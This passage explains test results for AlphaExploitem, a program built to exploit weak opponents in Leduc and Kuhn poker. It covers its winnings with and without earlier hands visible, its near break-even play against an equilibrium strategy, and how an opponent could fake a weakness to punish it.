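| AlphaExploitem, earlier hands hidden | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| AlphaExploitem, earlier hands visible | 0.38 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Best response to each opponent | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1.53 | 1.92 |

In Leduc poker, seeing earlier hands roughly doubled the program's winnings, even against opponents it had never met. In Kuhn poker, the program won almost all it could from familiar opponents but only about half from new ones. A hand of Kuhn poker reveals very little about a player's style, so without the earlier hands the program had little information about its opponent.

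The designers also tested AlphaExploitem in Leduc against an equilibrium strategy, and it came close to breaking even. This is weak evidence of safety, though the designers take it as evidence that AlphaExploitem did not give up basic strength to exploit weak players. In the same paper's tables, an overcautious Leduc player loses 0.03 chips per hand to the equilibrium strategy but 0.60 to a best response. The cautious Kuhn player breaks even with equilibrium but loses 0.25 to a best response. Measuring AlphaExploitem's safety would require a best response to AlphaExploitem itself, one that accounts for how it changes its play during a session.

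Almost all the test opponents played the same way throughout a session. One new Kuhn player switched between reckless betting and constant folding every 50 hands, regardless of how the program played. A human opponent could pretend to have a weakness and then punish the program for exploiting it. In rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes, this trick roughly breaks even, since each round of pretending loses as much as a later round can win. In poker the pots differ in size, so an opponent can fake a weakness by losing several small pots, then win a large one when the program tries to exploit it.
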